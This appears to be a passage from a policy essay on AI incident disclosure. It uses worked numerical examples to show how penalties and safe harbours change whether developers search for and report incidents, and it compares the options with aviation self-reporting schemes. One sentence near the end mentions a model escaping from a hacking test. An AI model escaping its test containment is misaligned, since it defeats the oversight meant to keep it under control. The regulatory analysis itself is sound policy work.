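Unlike the rule-breakers in Kaplow and Shavell's model, an AI developer often doesn't know whether it has had an incident, and it can choose how hard to look. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its logs contain an incident. If there is one, a search would find it 75% of the time and outsiders would find it 20% of the time. As before, the developer loses 20 if it discloses an incident and 60 if outsiders discover it. To encourage honest answers, a regulator now doubles the loss from discovery to 120 for a developer that knew about an incident and hid it.

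A developer that doesn't search expects to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 = 6. If it does search, it has a 37.5% chance of finding an incident. It will then disclose the incident and lose 20, since hiding it would mean losing 0.2 × 120 = 24 on average. This adds 0.375 × 20 = 7.5 to its expected loss. The 12.5% chance of missing an incident adds another 0.125 × 0.2 × 60 = 1.5. A developer that searches therefore expects to lose 9, even if the search itself is free, so it is better off not searching.

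| Rule | Expected cost without a search | Expected cost with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty for hiding an incident | 6 | 9 |
| The same, with a safe harbour | 6 | 5.25 |
| The same penalty for hiding or for not searching, with no safe harbour | 12 | 9 |

This is why punishing developers who honestly report bad news can discourage them from searching thoroughly. The penalty for hiding raises h, the chance that a developer admits what it finds, but can lower d, the chance that it finds anything. A safe harbour makes the search worthwhile only if the search costs less than 0.75. Penalising developers that did not look works better in this example, and the European Commission's power to fine companies for negligent answers could have that effect. The example leaves out the main benefit of searching, which is that a developer can fix a fault before it causes something worse.

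Comparing developers by the number of incidents they report penalizes those that search more carefully. If two developers each have four incidents, and one finds three while the other finds one, the more careful developer looks three times as dangerous. A regulator that publishes such counts should also publish how each developer searched.

### The argument over a safe harbour for AI

Supporters of a safe harbour, such as GovAI, can point to the airlines, which shared data they would never have given to the FAA directly. The case for a safe harbour is strongest where the chance of discovery is low, because penalties are then least likely to persuade developers to come forward.

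The main objection to a safe harbour is that it also rewards developers that would have disclosed anyway. Suppose ten developers each have an incident, and the chance of discovery is 0.6 for six of them and 0.2 for the other four. Without protection, only the six disclose, and each loses 20. With protection, all ten disclose, and each loses 10. The regulator gains four reports, but the six now lose half as much from an incident, so they have less reason to prevent the next one.

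Anonymity would also protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots, because there are so few AI companies. An employee who reported a model's escape from a hacking test might be one of 20 people who knew about it.

Aviation is also a weaker precedent for protecting companies than it seems. The ASRS waiver mainly protects individuals, and the FAA has separate schemes for companies that disclose their own violations, including one for aircraft manufacturers. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA need not accept a disclosure if it doubts that the company is fit to operate, and can shut the company down. An AI safe harbour that a regulator could withdraw so easily would do little to reassure a developer's lawyers.

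A narrower version would answer some of these objections. It could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence while letting them act on anything they learned elsewhere, as the FAA can. It could preserve victims' right to sue, although some developers would then stay silent. It could also require the developer to describe its search for incidents, so that a company could not gain protection by reporting one minor incident and ignoring the rest of its logs.

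ASAP suggests a way to avoid rewarding companies that were about to be caught. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, employers generally keep full discretion to investigate and discipline staff who report, except when the report is the only source of information about the event. Leniency is most useful in those cases, where the chance of discovery is lowest. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would get the most protection for an incident that nobody outside the company knew about, and Google would have got none for confirming break-ins that a newspaper had already reported.
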